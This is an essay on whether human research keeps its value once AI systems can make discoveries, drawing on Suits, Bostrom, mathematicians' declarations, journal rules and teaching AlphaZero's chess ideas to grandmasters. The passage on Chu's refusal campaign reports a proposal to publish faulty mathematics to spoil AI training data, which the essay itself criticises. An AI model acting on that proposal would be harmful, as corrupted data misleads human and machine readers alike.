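Chiang's editorial gives two reasons for continuing human science. The first is that human culture, of which science is a vital part, will probably survive, because parents have almost stopped choosing the gene therapy that would make their children metahuman. The second is that human researchers might find a way for adults to raise their own intelligence gradually, which metahumans might never think of looking for. This second reason depends on metahumans not caring much about ordinary people's needs. An AI that served human interests would look for the treatment itself, leaving only the argument from culture.

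4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) finds Chiang's picture of scientists interpreting someone else's discoveries "oddly familiar". A biologist also studies something that she didn't make and that nobody designed for her to understand. Chiang's scientists are still finding out things that no human knows. They may have more real inquiry left than people with a perfectly helpful AI that could explain anything on request.

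### What chess does and doesn't show

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Lederman notes that chess has never been more popular. Human Go players improved after machines overtook them. A speaker at Togelius's conference suggested that people could likewise do science as a hobby while computers did the real research. Togelius, who loves games, replied that he found playing them far less meaningful than advancing human knowledge.

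Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because without them she would have no game. A chess player's goal exists only within the rules. If she secretly copies a computer's moves, she hasn't achieved what she was trying to do, and a computer's win in a different game doesn't change her own.

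Research usually aims at something outside the activity. A chemist who wants to know which molecule blocks an enzyme has what she wanted as soon as an AI tells her. If she refuses to look at the answer, she is creating an obstacle for herself, and her work becomes more like a game, such as golf. Mathematics is already a game at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers work without computers on problems that the organisers have already solved. Many of them love it, but it isn't considered research.

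The comparison with chess gives some hope to people who inquire in order to understand, but very little to those who want to add to what is known. An AI can't understand a proof for someone else, any more than it can win her chess game for her. Someone who wants to understand why the primes are distributed as they are has nearly as much left to do even after an AI has found the explanation.

The comparison with games is not entirely comforting, even for players. The Go player Lee Sedol, who retired after losing to AlphaGo, said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Lederman thinks he would feel the same about philosophy, though he suspects that a later generation will rightly revise the values he and Lee hold.

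### Games and purpose in a solved world

Suits imagined a Utopia where machines meet every need and people already have all the knowledge they want. One inhabitant, William Seeker, loves research but can keep doing it only by ignoring the answers, like someone who does a crossword without looking at the solution. Suits concluded that Seeker would be playing a game, and that games would be the only thing left worth doing.

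Near the end of the book, people like Seeker find this unbearable. They convince themselves that long-solved scientific problems need solving again, call the computers enemies of humanity and finally pass laws against them. Suits published this 47 years before Togelius spoke up at his conference. Anyone who defends human research in a solved world has to explain how they differ from the people in Suits's story.

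Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) gives Seeker some support. Hurka argues that games are valuable because they are difficult, even when the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. But he rejects Suits's claim that playing games is the highest good, because a difficult activity is better still if its goal is also worth achieving. On this view, research that an oracle had made unnecessary would still have value because it is difficult, but not the added value of achieving a worthwhile goal.

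Bradford's account may value some difficult work too highly. Lederman mentions William Shanks, who calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873 and got almost 200 of them wrong. If someone spent years repeating the calculation today, when she could get the digits from her phone, Bradford's account suggests that her effort would be worth as much as his. Most people would probably find it a little sad. Shanks had to work by hand because there was no other way to get the digits. Effort seems to lose some of its point when a person creates the difficulty just to overcome it.

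This objection largely doesn't apply to understanding. Calculating digits by hand is needless because a machine can supply the same digits, but a person doesn't understand a proof until she has thought it through. An AI can remove the wasted effort from following a proof and leave the necessary thinking, which has an obvious point.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world" in which even this protection is gone, because people's efforts serve no practical purpose and human nature has become fully malleable. Bostrom distinguishes the end of paid work from a deeper redundancy that extends to things people do for themselves. For example, tiny machines in the body could keep someone fit without exercise. Perhaps a machine could also alter a person's brain so that she understood a proof without having thought about it, which would make even the effort of understanding optional.

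Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a future in which people have finished all worthwhile science, or what remains needs a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. People could still contemplate the truths they had discovered. But Bostrom suspects that interest runs out, so that a person might exhaust even Shakespeare after some decades of study, whereas she could enjoy a cup of tea on her 200th birthday as much as ever. This would be a problem without AI too, because people can discover evolution only once, and if great discoveries are finite, human scientists would eventually make them all.

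Bostrom also looks for purposes that would survive in a solved world. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists several, including honouring the traditions of one's elders and the "gift of purpose", in which a friend needs you personally to do something. A grandfather might want his granddaughter to work out for herself how his sundial tells the time, and asking an AI wouldn't give him what he wanted. Teachers have always set problems whose answers they already know, and students don't usually conclude that the exercise is a sham, so the grandfather's request may be less contrived than it sounds. But students normally expect to use what they learn one day, and in a solved world nobody would need them to.

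### Whether rediscovery is enough

If people can't be the first to discover things, they might still rediscover them. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan grew up in India with little access to recent work, and G. H. Hardy, who brought him to Cambridge, estimated that about two-thirds of his best Indian work was rediscovery. Ramanujan still found those results himself, and the work was no easier because someone in Europe had done it first, so he achieved a great deal by any of the accounts of achievement above.

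Hardy thought the years Ramanujan spent rediscovering known theorems were largely wasted. One reason to agree is that Ramanujan could have been proving something new. That reason wouldn't apply in a solved world, where a person who rediscovers a theorem isn't neglecting a more useful one. Rediscovery might then be a good way to spend one's life, even though it was a poor use of Ramanujan's talent.

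Hampshire, a young mathematician, wrote *The Dark Night of Mathematics* in distress after AI systems produced a run of counterexamples to well-known conjectures. He thinks mathematicians who talk about their future role in appreciating and teaching AI's proofs are avoiding what hurts most. For him, creating new mathematics is one of the ways people have encountered the divine. Learning old mathematics can move him too, but he believes this is because another person once walked the same path. He compares human mathematics to the Talmud, a conversation that has lasted for thousands of years. A proof that a machine found first would not put its reader in conversation with another person.

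Hampshire's account can't be complete, because the first person to prove a theorem had nobody to follow and presumably found it no less moving. People also feel wonder at snowflakes and galaxies, which no person made. He seems to describe two different goods, the thrill of seeing something for the first time and the company of other minds. A reader can still have much of that company, since machines can't erase what people proved in the past, and there is more of it than she could work through in a lifetime. But new discoveries would depend on the machines.

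A person who rediscovers a result can therefore understand it, achieve something difficult and, if she hasn't seen the answer, feel surprise, but she can't add to collective knowledge. For someone like Togelius, that contribution is what matters. Others may miss it less than they expected, as people do who climb mountains that have a cable car to the top.

### Are researchers just defending their own importance?

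Researchers have an obvious interest in believing that research gives life meaning. Lederman admits that his parents raised him to admire discovery, and that he learned to think the prize goes to whoever is first. He warns that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of other people's suffering because you lost the chance to be a hero. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* suggests that part of the excitement of becoming a mathematician was the dream of becoming a hero, although most science has always been collective, with each person adding a little.

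The objection is stronger because so few people do research. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or roughly one person in 860. If discovery were essential to a good life, nearly everyone who has ever lived would have missed out on one. It seems much more likely that people can live very well without it. If AI took over discovery, researchers would then lose something that almost nobody else has, and the rest of humanity might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for better medicine.

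Researchers have an interest in believing that human inquiry is valuable in itself, so their strong feelings are weaker evidence for it than they would otherwise be. The belief could still be true, just as nurses have an interest in thinking that care matters and are right. In *Making AI Political*, another post from the same month, Togelius says that most people want to matter and to have their expertise recognised. If that need is the real source of the distress, other kinds of work or service could perhaps meet it, and science would not be special in this respect.

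The suspicion that researchers invent the value of inquiry to protect themselves applies mainly to being first and to contributing, because those bring prizes and jobs. It hardly applies to understanding. A retired bus driver who reads about black holes every evening gains no status from it and may never tell anyone. If people with nothing to gain still want to know why things are as they are, researchers aren't simply inventing the value.

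### The reversal test

People may also prefer human science because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to check for this bias. If someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, we can ask her whether a change in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she thinks it would, she needs to explain why the present level is about right. If she can't, she may prefer it just because she is used to it.

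Someone who regrets that AI will leave people less to discover should also consider leaving them more, for example by destroying every record of calculus so that the next generation could have the pleasure of inventing it. Almost everyone would be appalled by this. Yet it would be a remarkable coincidence if the amount left to discover in our own lifetimes were exactly the right amount.

She has a good but limited answer. Without calculus, engineers couldn't design safe bridges, and people would die. This practical harm, rather than habit, explains why we shouldn't destroy knowledge now. But in a solved world, machines would keep the bridges standing no matter what people forgot. Someone who thinks discovery is one of the best things in life should then be willing to consider hiding some known answers so that others can find them. A few people might welcome that, but the rest would have to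 admit that they care less about discovery than they thought, or that they value understanding more.

In their double reversal test, Bostrom and Ord also ask whether people would choose the present situation if they had first got used to a different one. A generation might grow up with a reliable oracle and be content to spend their time learning and talking about its findings. If they would refuse an offer to switch it off so that they could do original research, our own wish to avoid their situation looks more like habit. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard found something similar in 2010, when he told students to imagine that they had been living in Nozick's experience machine all along. In some versions of the story, only about half wanted to leave.

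These tests show that the preference needs a defence, but they don't rule one out. The oracle's generation would also be biased towards their own way of life, so their refusal wouldn't prove that they were better off. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably want to keep a valuable thing because it exists and is valuable, even if they could replace it with something somewhat better. For example, someone might refuse to swap an old cathedral for a finer new one. Cohen's view would justify some reluctance to let human science end, but it wouldn't show that a world without human science was worse for the people born there.

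Lederman reaches a similar position by thinking about the dialects of the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have words for every stage of preparing chestnuts, but young people no longer speak them. He says the loss is worth grieving, but that few people there would go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects to grieve for human discovery in the same way, without believing that the world will be worse overall.

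### What people owe to later generations

Hadari and Koberda base their case on the claim that human flourishing is an end in itself, not on how today's researchers feel. Flourishing, in their view, includes developing one's capacities for thought, imagination and judgement. It also includes taking part in intellectual life, even when somebody else already knows the answer. They add that people's duties to later generations include preserving the conditions for developing these capacities. They conclude that we should not let the communities that train people to inquire disappear. They call this intergenerational epistemic stewardship, and consider it the strongest reason for preserving what they call human intellectual agency.

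The argument avoids several objections to valuing discovery. It doesn't require anyone to be first or to contribute to the frontier, and it doesn't depend on today's universities or journals surviving. It is also an argument for keeping an option open. People in the future can still choose to drink tea and talk to their friends instead, but they can't join a community of mathematicians if the last one closed a century earlier. People learn to inquire from each other, so a tradition that lapses for a generation may be hard to restart.

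Part of this depends on doubts about AI that the solved world sets aside. Hadari and Koberda say that we could not assume AI would rebuild the tradition if people let it die. A reliable, helpful AI that taught better than any human could probably rebuild it, at least for people who wanted it to. The duty is therefore most pressing while nobody knows whether AI will turn out that way, as is the case now.

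The duty also needs limits. Earlier generations let many crafts and languages disappear, and few people think this was always wrong. Hadari and Koberda's argument therefore works only if inquiry matters more to flourishing than basket-weaving or the dialects of a valley. This is plausible if inquiry means trying to understand the world, since curiosity seems to be part of nearly every human life, but much less so if it means working as a professional number theorist. So the argument supports giving everyone the chance to learn to investigate something properly, but it does not settle how many people should do research for a living.

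Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that the value of understanding may justify a person in doing science, but not a funder in paying for slower science. John Rawls held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the state may not subsidise universities or opera on the grounds that they are intrinsically valuable if other taxpayers bear a significant cost and get nothing in return. A taxpayer with no interest in topology could fairly ask why she should pay for someone else to rediscover it.

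Ronald Dworkin's *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* (1985) argues that a state can support art without judging which lives are best, because it is passing on a rich culture that gives later people more to choose from. The same reasoning could support stewardship of human inquiry. But it justifies only keeping such inquiry possible, which might take some good teachers, libraries and working research groups. A particle collider that cost billions would be hard to defend this way if an AI could already predict its results accurately.

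Kontorovich thinks mathematics would survive even if all outside research funding disappeared. He expects that people will continue to want minds capable of deep thought, that studying mathematics will remain one of the best ways to develop one, and that students will pay to learn it from other people. Koberda asks why they would choose mathematics if AI had already explored every path and much of the training was unpleasant. Kontorovich admits he can't derive the value of deep thought from anything more basic, so he takes it as an axiom. As evidence that the training works, he cites Abraham Lincoln, who studied Euclid until he knew what it meant to demonstrate something.

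## Rules and institutions meant to keep research human-led

Kontorovich is content to rely on people's continuing desire to think deeply, but many other researchers also want rules. In 2026 they proposed tests for deciding which work to give to AI, a declaration for mathematicians, new duties for journals and even a boycott. Anyone writing such rules has to deal with researchers' private use of chatbots, which nobody can see, and with the companies behind the chatbots, which don't answer to universities.

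### A test for handing work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test that researchers can apply to each task in a project. The first part, human understanding, allows a task to go to AI only if the scientific community will still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and will keep the skills to do so. The second, human direction, requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. Institutions and the communities that research affects decide its goals, priorities and uses, while scientists decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. The two groups share some decisions, such as how much evidence to demand when a mistake would have serious consequences.

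A single researcher will find it hard to apply the requirement about understanding, because it concerns a whole community. A laboratory that hands its statistics to AI still meets the requirement if plenty of people elsewhere can do statistics. But if every laboratory does the same, the skill may disappear without any of them having broken the rule. Heidari and Mohseni partly address this by recommending default practices for each stage of research, which a field can change if it finds a better way to meet the requirement.

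Advocates of human-led research try to avoid rules that depend on private behaviour. Nobody else can tell whether a scientist interpreted her data before asking an AI to do it, so they recommend interpreting the data first as good practice rather than requiring it. But reviewers and colleagues can check whether she can defend her interpretation without AI, and can insist that a named person answer for each research question and conclusion.

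### One project from question to peer review

In a hypothetical example, a government funds research on drought, and a group of plant scientists asks an AI which genes might help wheat survive it. The AI suggests 400. The government has set the research priority, and the scientists have to choose the gene. The group's leader puts her name to the choice, gives her reasons and must be free to turn down the AI's favourite. She picks a gene that seems to make roots grow deeper. The AI then finds 200 earlier papers, and the group reads the 15 that its argument relies on. Heidari and Mohseni would want the group's paper to list those 15 as core references and the others as skimmed.

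Next, the AI recommends a statistical method for comparing roots in different soils. The group can adopt the method once its members understand it well enough to judge whether it suits their problem. The group's doctoral student first looks for a method himself, because the search teaches him about the problem. He also measures roots and writes analyses without AI until his supervisor considers him competent. After that, AI can measure the roots in thousands of photographs.

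Other fields would set different limits on what AI may do. In a systematic review, AI can find and screen the studies, since researchers gain their understanding mainly from synthesizing them. An ethnographer can't delegate her conversations in the same way, because her method depends on her relationship with the people she studies.

Heidari and Mohseni allow AI to do the most when a research group checks its own work. AI can rerun the code and correct a mislabelled axis with little supervision. But if it finds that someone mixed up two data fields, and the correction halves a gene's apparent effect, the scientists must work out what went wrong and why the correction is right so that they can still defend their result.

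The scientists then write down what they think the results mean before they ask the AI for other interpretations. The AI might point out that the plants with deep roots grew in looser soil. The scientists work out their argument themselves and let the AI polish the prose, which particularly helps people writing in a second language. When they submit the paper, the journal can use AI to check the statistics and references, but a reviewer whose name the editor knows has to understand the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. Another laboratory may use AI to replicate the result.

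A careless group could comply with much of this on paper. Its leader might accept the AI's first suggestion every time and learn the reasons for it the night before she met a grant panel. If she could answer every question, she would understand the choice, but the panel still wouldn't know whether she had made it. It therefore seems harder to check whether researchers direct their work than whether they understand it. Radiologists often followed an AI's suggestion even when it was wrong, so researchers may rarely use their authority to refuse.

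### Findings that nobody can explain yet

Even if every research group followed these practices, AI could still produce verified findings faster than people could understand them. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the backlog:

- Labelling: a paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- Dependence: an argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
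- Building understanding: funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and universities give credit for it as research.
- Priority: this work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should pursue.

Under these rules, Alpöge's announcement of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have carried a label saying that nobody could yet explain the whole proof. A mathematician who used the theorem in a paper would mention this, and Rubinstein could list his guide as research when he applied for a grant. The proof would come near the front of the queue because many theorems depend on the hypothesis.

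A label is more useful than a statement about how the author used AI, because reviewers can check it by asking her to explain the result. But a yes-or-no label handles partial understanding poorly, and the dependence rule could produce too many warnings. If 5% of findings were not understood, and each new paper relied on 20 findings chosen at random, about 64% of papers would need a warning. Almost every paper would need one if it also had to count the findings behind those 20. Readers might soon ignore the warnings unless authors said which finding was involved and how much of the argument depended on it.

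None of these rules stops a hospital from using an unexplained drug that works. Heidari and Mohseni separately allow the research itself to skip the work of understanding in an emergency, for example by leaving both investigation and interpretation to AI. This exception has four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide on it democratically, researchers must disclose it, and the results must get priority for later explanation. Humans must still direct the research throughout.

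Their reason for a formal exception is that people will put speed first in some emergencies anyway, and it is better if they do so openly. But the exception could be slow to use. A parliament that began debating it after a new virus appeared might lose the weeks it was meant to save, so it would probably have to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. It is also hard to see how people could fully direct the research while AI did all the interpreting, since they would have to rely on the AI's word to judge what the findings meant for them.

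### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have gone furthest toward a common position. About 60 people from 10 countries, including philosophers, historians and computer scientists, met at Leiden University in September 2025. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which it published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed it, and 2,616 people had signed it by 19 June.

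The declaration sets out five values and a threat to each. Proofs should give certainty and understanding, but AI can write wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones. Mathematicians should take credit and responsibility for their own results, but AI models often fail to cite the people whose work they draw on. Anyone should be able to check an argument without secret knowledge or equipment, but universities may start rewarding the use of AI for its own sake, which would put people without access to it at a disadvantage. Mathematicians should judge results by shared standards of depth and difficulty, but companies announce their results in press releases before mathematicians can judge them. Mathematicians should also choose their own direction, but companies may favour questions because they suit automation.

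The recommendations are voluntary, and the declaration leaves it to professional organisations to add provisions of their own. Some would be much easier to check than others:

| Who should act | Main recommendations | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mathematicians | Disclose tools, answer for correctness, credit earlier work, and consider less powerful or non-proprietary tools even if results take longer | Whether a paper has a disclosure section and sound references, but not whether the disclosure is complete |
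| Mathematical societies and non-profit funders | Write policies for publishing and reviewing, insist on peer-reviewed publication, and support laboratories independent of industry | Policies and budgets |
| Governments | Regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' legal protection, and pay for public computing | Laws and budgets |
| Companies and the mathematicians who work with them | Meet the standards mathematicians expect of colleagues, and let employees speak openly about company policy | What the company publishes, but little of what happens inside it |

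The declaration suggests that mathematical societies might require a human description of the central arguments in any proof that AI produces. This requirement is close to Heidari and Mohseni's idea of an understood finding. An editor could enforce it by sending back papers that lack the description. But an AI could also write the description, so the editor would still need to question the author.

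The signatures show that many mathematicians share these concerns, but not that they have changed how they work. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, the support is unprecedented, and efforts to get people to respect the principles are just beginning.

### Journals, the European Commission and supporters of AI scientists

Journals' rules on AI are already fairly similar. Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, list the common ones: an AI can't be an author, and human authors must take full responsibility, disclose any substantial use of AI to generate material, check its output, and keep confidential material out of insecure systems. The usual reason for not allowing AI authors is that somebody must answer for the work. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*,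 apply this rule even to AI that can do research independently, because nobody can hold such a system morally responsible.

A mathematician could obey all five rules while publishing a proof she doesn't understand. She would sign the paper, disclose her use of AI, have Lean check the proof and accept the blame for any mistake. Branas and Levine also think the rules overlook a deeper point, that science is an evolving system that depends on independence, scepticism, chance discoveries and competing approaches. They want research questions and final judgements about evidence to come from humans. Heidari and Mohseni agree with much of this, but object that such guidance tends to sort tools into categories or to depend partly on what AI currently does badly.

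The European Commission's non-binding guidelines for using generative AI in research, which reached their fourth edition in October 2026, are also based on research integrity. The first edition, from 2024, told researchers to avoid substantial use of generative AI in peer review because it might be biased or wrong and might expose unpublished work. An accurate AI running on a journal's own computers would remove most of those worries. Heidari and Mohseni would still want a human reviewer, since one purpose of review is to find out whether another person can understand the paper.

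In a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Hochberg and Thrall argued for compulsory human judgement in peer review. They warn that science could reorganise around AI evaluators. This might happen without anyone planning it. If an AI decided which papers a journal accepted, scientists would learn what it accepted and choose their projects accordingly, even if people still formally chose every research question.

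Jimenez and colleagues want scientists to embrace AI systems that propose, test and criticise hypotheses, but they think the institutions of science will break if they don't change. They fear a flood of plausible but false papers, and laboratories that all use the same AI in the same way. They also think it is impossible to police the disclosure of AI use. They suggest that a paper produced with AI could instead come with a machine-readable record of how AI contributed, and with the programs needed to run the whole analysis again. They also propose that AI should need a person's explicit, recorded permission before it starts a physical experiment or takes any irreversible physical action. Companies that rent out automated laboratories could enforce this by refusing to run experiments without that permission.

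Such records would make it much easier to verify a result. They wouldn't show that anyone understood it, although Jimenez and colleagues also regard understanding as a human responsibility. Heidari and Mohseni's oral questioning would show whether someone understood the result, but not whether the program ran correctly, so a journal could use both records and questioning.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) proposes that universities stop trying to compete with companies at the technological frontier. They could instead concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracking where knowledge comes from and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This would be cheaper than building rival AI systems, but universities that gave up too much of their own research could lose the skill of judging it, which people learn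 largely by doing research.

### Changing what universities test and reward

Universities judge people mainly by what they publish. Baker points out that hiring and prize committees use a journal's prestige as a sign of a paper's quality, and the paper's quality as a sign of its author's ability. He asks who will separate human contributions from those of AI if journals don't.

In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt offered Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. In February 2026, he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). If he is right, even an outstanding paper will soon be weak evidence that its author is an expert.

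Heidari and Mohseni would therefore test the person, by having doctoral students defend their methods aloud, carry out analyses in front of examiners and criticise work they hadn't seen before. Universities can run these tests without knowing whether a student used AI at home, and the tests assess the ability to contest a claim as well as to explain one. But if three examiners each spent an hour with each of 300 job applicants, it would take 900 hours of their time, so a committee could test only a shortlist. It would probably choose the shortlist from publications, which brings back part of the problem. Live tests can also penalise people who are nervous or think slowly but well.

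Heidari and Mohseni want universities to judge established researchers on a few works they choose themselves, and to give more credit for textbooks, review articles and teaching. They would judge mentoring by former students' later independent work, where those students find jobs, and what they write about their supervisor. Counting papers written with students would be easier, but AI makes that number easy to inflate. The better measures take years to become available, though, and a young professor may come up for promotion before her first student has graduated.

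Funders would treat time spent on mentoring as a legitimate cost of research. They would also ask applicants to state in an AI-use plan which stages of a project will involve AI and how the team will continue to understand and control the work. Applicants might otherwise ask an AI to write the plan, so a funder could compare it with what the team was able to explain at the end of the project.

Baziotis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Utilitiarian Human Activity*, doubts that any such reform can last. He argues that universities pay researchers for being useful and measure usefulness in papers and grants. His example is Katalin Karikó, whose university demoted her for failing to win grants and who later shared a Nobel Prize for work behind the mRNA vaccines. He therefore expects a proposal to reward hard work as well as output to fail once machines produce better output, unless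 people create institutions that value human research for some other reason. Research might then become a hobby, as chess is, and he would partly welcome that.

That objection is strong against rewarding effort but weaker against rewarding teaching and explanation, which are useful to the public in their own right. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, Chu argues that taxpayers get little from most new theorems and much more from mathematicians teaching calculus to future engineers and training graduate students. A university could pay for those services even if AI proved every theorem. Chu's argument fails only if AI also becomes the better teacher and students are happy to learn from it.

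### What institutions have adopted

Most of these reforms are still proposals, but some institutions have acted on the large volume of AI-written work. Jimenez and colleagues report that arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before review, now penalises people who submit unchecked AI errors such as references to papers that don't exist. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, so moderators don't need to know how the author wrote the paper. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some people submitted more than 40 in a single round.

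Limits on the number of papers are also easy to check, because an editor only has to count each author's papers. Heidari and Mohseni want journals and conferences to restrict how many papers each author can submit, and Chu supports a yearly limit on publications. People could get round a limit by trading authorship, and a fair rule would need exceptions for fields such as particle physics, where one person may sign many papers by large teams. Even so, a limit would make researchers choose which of their papers were worth a reviewer's time.

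The organisers of EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology, used an AI system called ReviewerToo to study how good AI-written reviews are. Another project, Parallel arXiv, proposes a separate, automated review process for AI-generated papers. If it were widely adopted, human reviewers could spend their time on papers written by people, though dishonest authors would still have reason to send AI-generated papers to human reviewers.

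There is little evidence about the effects of these measures. Many journals now require authors to disclose AI use, but Jimenez and colleagues say it is unclear whether this has changed what researchers do. They add that few funders track whether the projects they support use a variety of methods, although a funder could do so from its own records.

Some mathematicians want to protect work done without AI. Max Weinreich has called on departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, restrict students' use of it, and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) points out that he leaves unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite results that depended on AI. If it couldn't, and AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a number theorist would have to work as if the hypothesis were still unproved. If it could, the label would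 describe how she had worked but not what her results depended on, and she would also need Heidari and Mohseni's dependence rule.

A department could only partly check whether people were working without AI, for example by examining students in person. It would have to take the word of a professor who worked at home. Reserving jobs for people who want to work without AI might still be worth trying, because they would have less reason to cheat than people who were required to. But they would need protection from competition, or they would soon have fewer papers than their colleagues and lose the next promotion.

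### Abstainers and the companies

In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu gives an example of the pressure on mathematicians who choose not to use AI. She had a promising plan for proving a result, and she estimated that a colleague who heard it would need three to six months to write out the roughly 70-page proof. An AI might do it far faster for around $200. She therefore has a reason to keep her ideas secret, and someone who uses AI can start months later and still finish before a mathematician who refuses to use it.

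Each mathematician may be better off using AI whatever the others do, even if most would prefer that nobody used it. Asking people to abstain does little to change this. Chu's more practical suggestion is to reward people less for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. Someone who quickly generated a proof she didn't understand would then gain less, and nobody would have to catch her using AI. A university could start doing this alone, although its staff might be at a disadvantage if they later applied for jobs at places that still counted theorems.

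None of this binds AI companies, as Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge. They instead offer a standard for judging companies. A company helps human understanding if it releases its results openly with proofs that a computer can check, or pays for people to study them. It hinders understanding if it releases results faster than people can examine them, or in a form that nobody else can reproduce. OpenAI's October release did well on openness, since many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but badly on speed, since all 722 arrived at once.

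Researchers have some influence over companies because they can choose which systems to use. Heidari and Mohseni propose open or publicly governed models for science, so that a few companies' design choices don't determine which questions are easy to pursue. The Leiden Declaration's public laboratories and computers would serve a similar purpose. A public model would be easy to inspect, but it would help only if it were good enough for researchers to want to use it. It also wouldn't preserve their skills if they relied on it as heavily as on a commercial one.

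### The call for refusal

Coda Story reports that Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, published her first essay on 2 August 2026, the day after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results. She asked mathematicians not to work for AI companies, check proofs for them or accept their gifts. She also considered it unethical, for the time being, to ask an AI to prove a new theorem, and wanted papers that used AI to include the full conversations with it.

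At that point she could accept a field in which most people had voted to use AI on a famous problem, but she has since rejected even that. In her later essay, she argues that companies profit from every important theorem their systems prove, and use the prestige to build machines that could harm nearly everyone. She calls for a continuing moratorium on asking AI to prove new theorems. Her proposals for pressuring companies include a boycott, keeping new mathematics out of their training data, and publishing faulty mathematics to spoil that data. Publishing faulty mathematics would also mislead human readers, which conflicts with the aim of protecting human understanding.

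Chu doesn't think everyone has a duty to refuse AI. She agrees with a friend, Marcel Goh, that a doctor would be wrong to reject a tool that let her diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately. Pure mathematicians are free to refuse because hardly anyone outside mathematics depends on how fast they work. Her argument therefore doesn't extend easily to medical research.

Noah Smith, the economics writer behind Noahpinion, thinks mathematicians are extremely unlikely to follow her and would fail if they tried, but he doesn't say why.

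One weakness of Chu's plan is that it relies on companies needing mathematicians to check proofs and explain the results. That need was plausible in August but much less so by the end of November. Volunteers certified Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, using software that anyone could run, so a few willing people would have been enough even if most mathematicians had refused. Anthropic also employed its own mathematicians.

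She concedes most of the practical objections. People can lie about using AI, those who abstain will lose out, other countries may not cooperate, and a worldwide ban is unlikely to work. She is more interested in the objection that a ban could leave people understanding less mathematics, because they would miss everything AI might have taught them. She accepts that mathematics would advance more slowly, but thinks that people would lose interest in the subject if AI did all the proving, and that the moral case against the companies holds either way.

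If the goal is to stop AI mathematics, Smith is probably right that refusal would fail, since companies can continue without the profession's permission. A more limited refusal could still succeed. Weinreich wants departments to ensure that mathematicians who work without AI survive at least as a minority, and a few dozen departments could do that whatever OpenAI did. They would have to find the money and persuade students that such a career had a future.

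Young mathematicians may leave before it is clear whether any of these plans work. Chu reports that the doctoral students her age she has talked to overwhelmingly agree that they will leave if AI makes their working conditions worse. Her evidence comes from conversations with friends and colleagues rather than a survey, and people who say they will leave often stay. But nearly every proposal for keeping research human-led depends on new people wanting to join, which journals and universities cannot require.

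## AI systems designed to leave people able to inquire

Journals and universities can change their requirements for researchers, but those requirements don't affect a student alone with a chatbot that will answer anything. Developers could change the chatbot instead. The mildest designs withhold nothing and aim to teach people what the AI has worked out. Others require people to attempt a problem before seeing the answer, or refer some questions to human experts. The most drastic proposal is for a very capable AI to leave some problems for people to solve.

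### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. It could not explain its moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside the program for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

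When AlphaZero evaluates a position, one layer of its neural network produces 16,384 numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the position a score for that idea. The researchers searched for weights that gave higher scores along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected, while keeping as many weights as possible close to zero. Suppose there were only two numbers, 5 and 2 after the chosen move and 1 and 2 after a rejected one. Weights of 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 1, so the first number might represent the idea behind AlphaZero's choice.

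To find which of these sets of weights were useful for teaching, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated an idea, then checked whether it chose the final version's move in positions it hadn't seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those ideas about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

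The grandmasters, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, which consisted of moves with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same ideas. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
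|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
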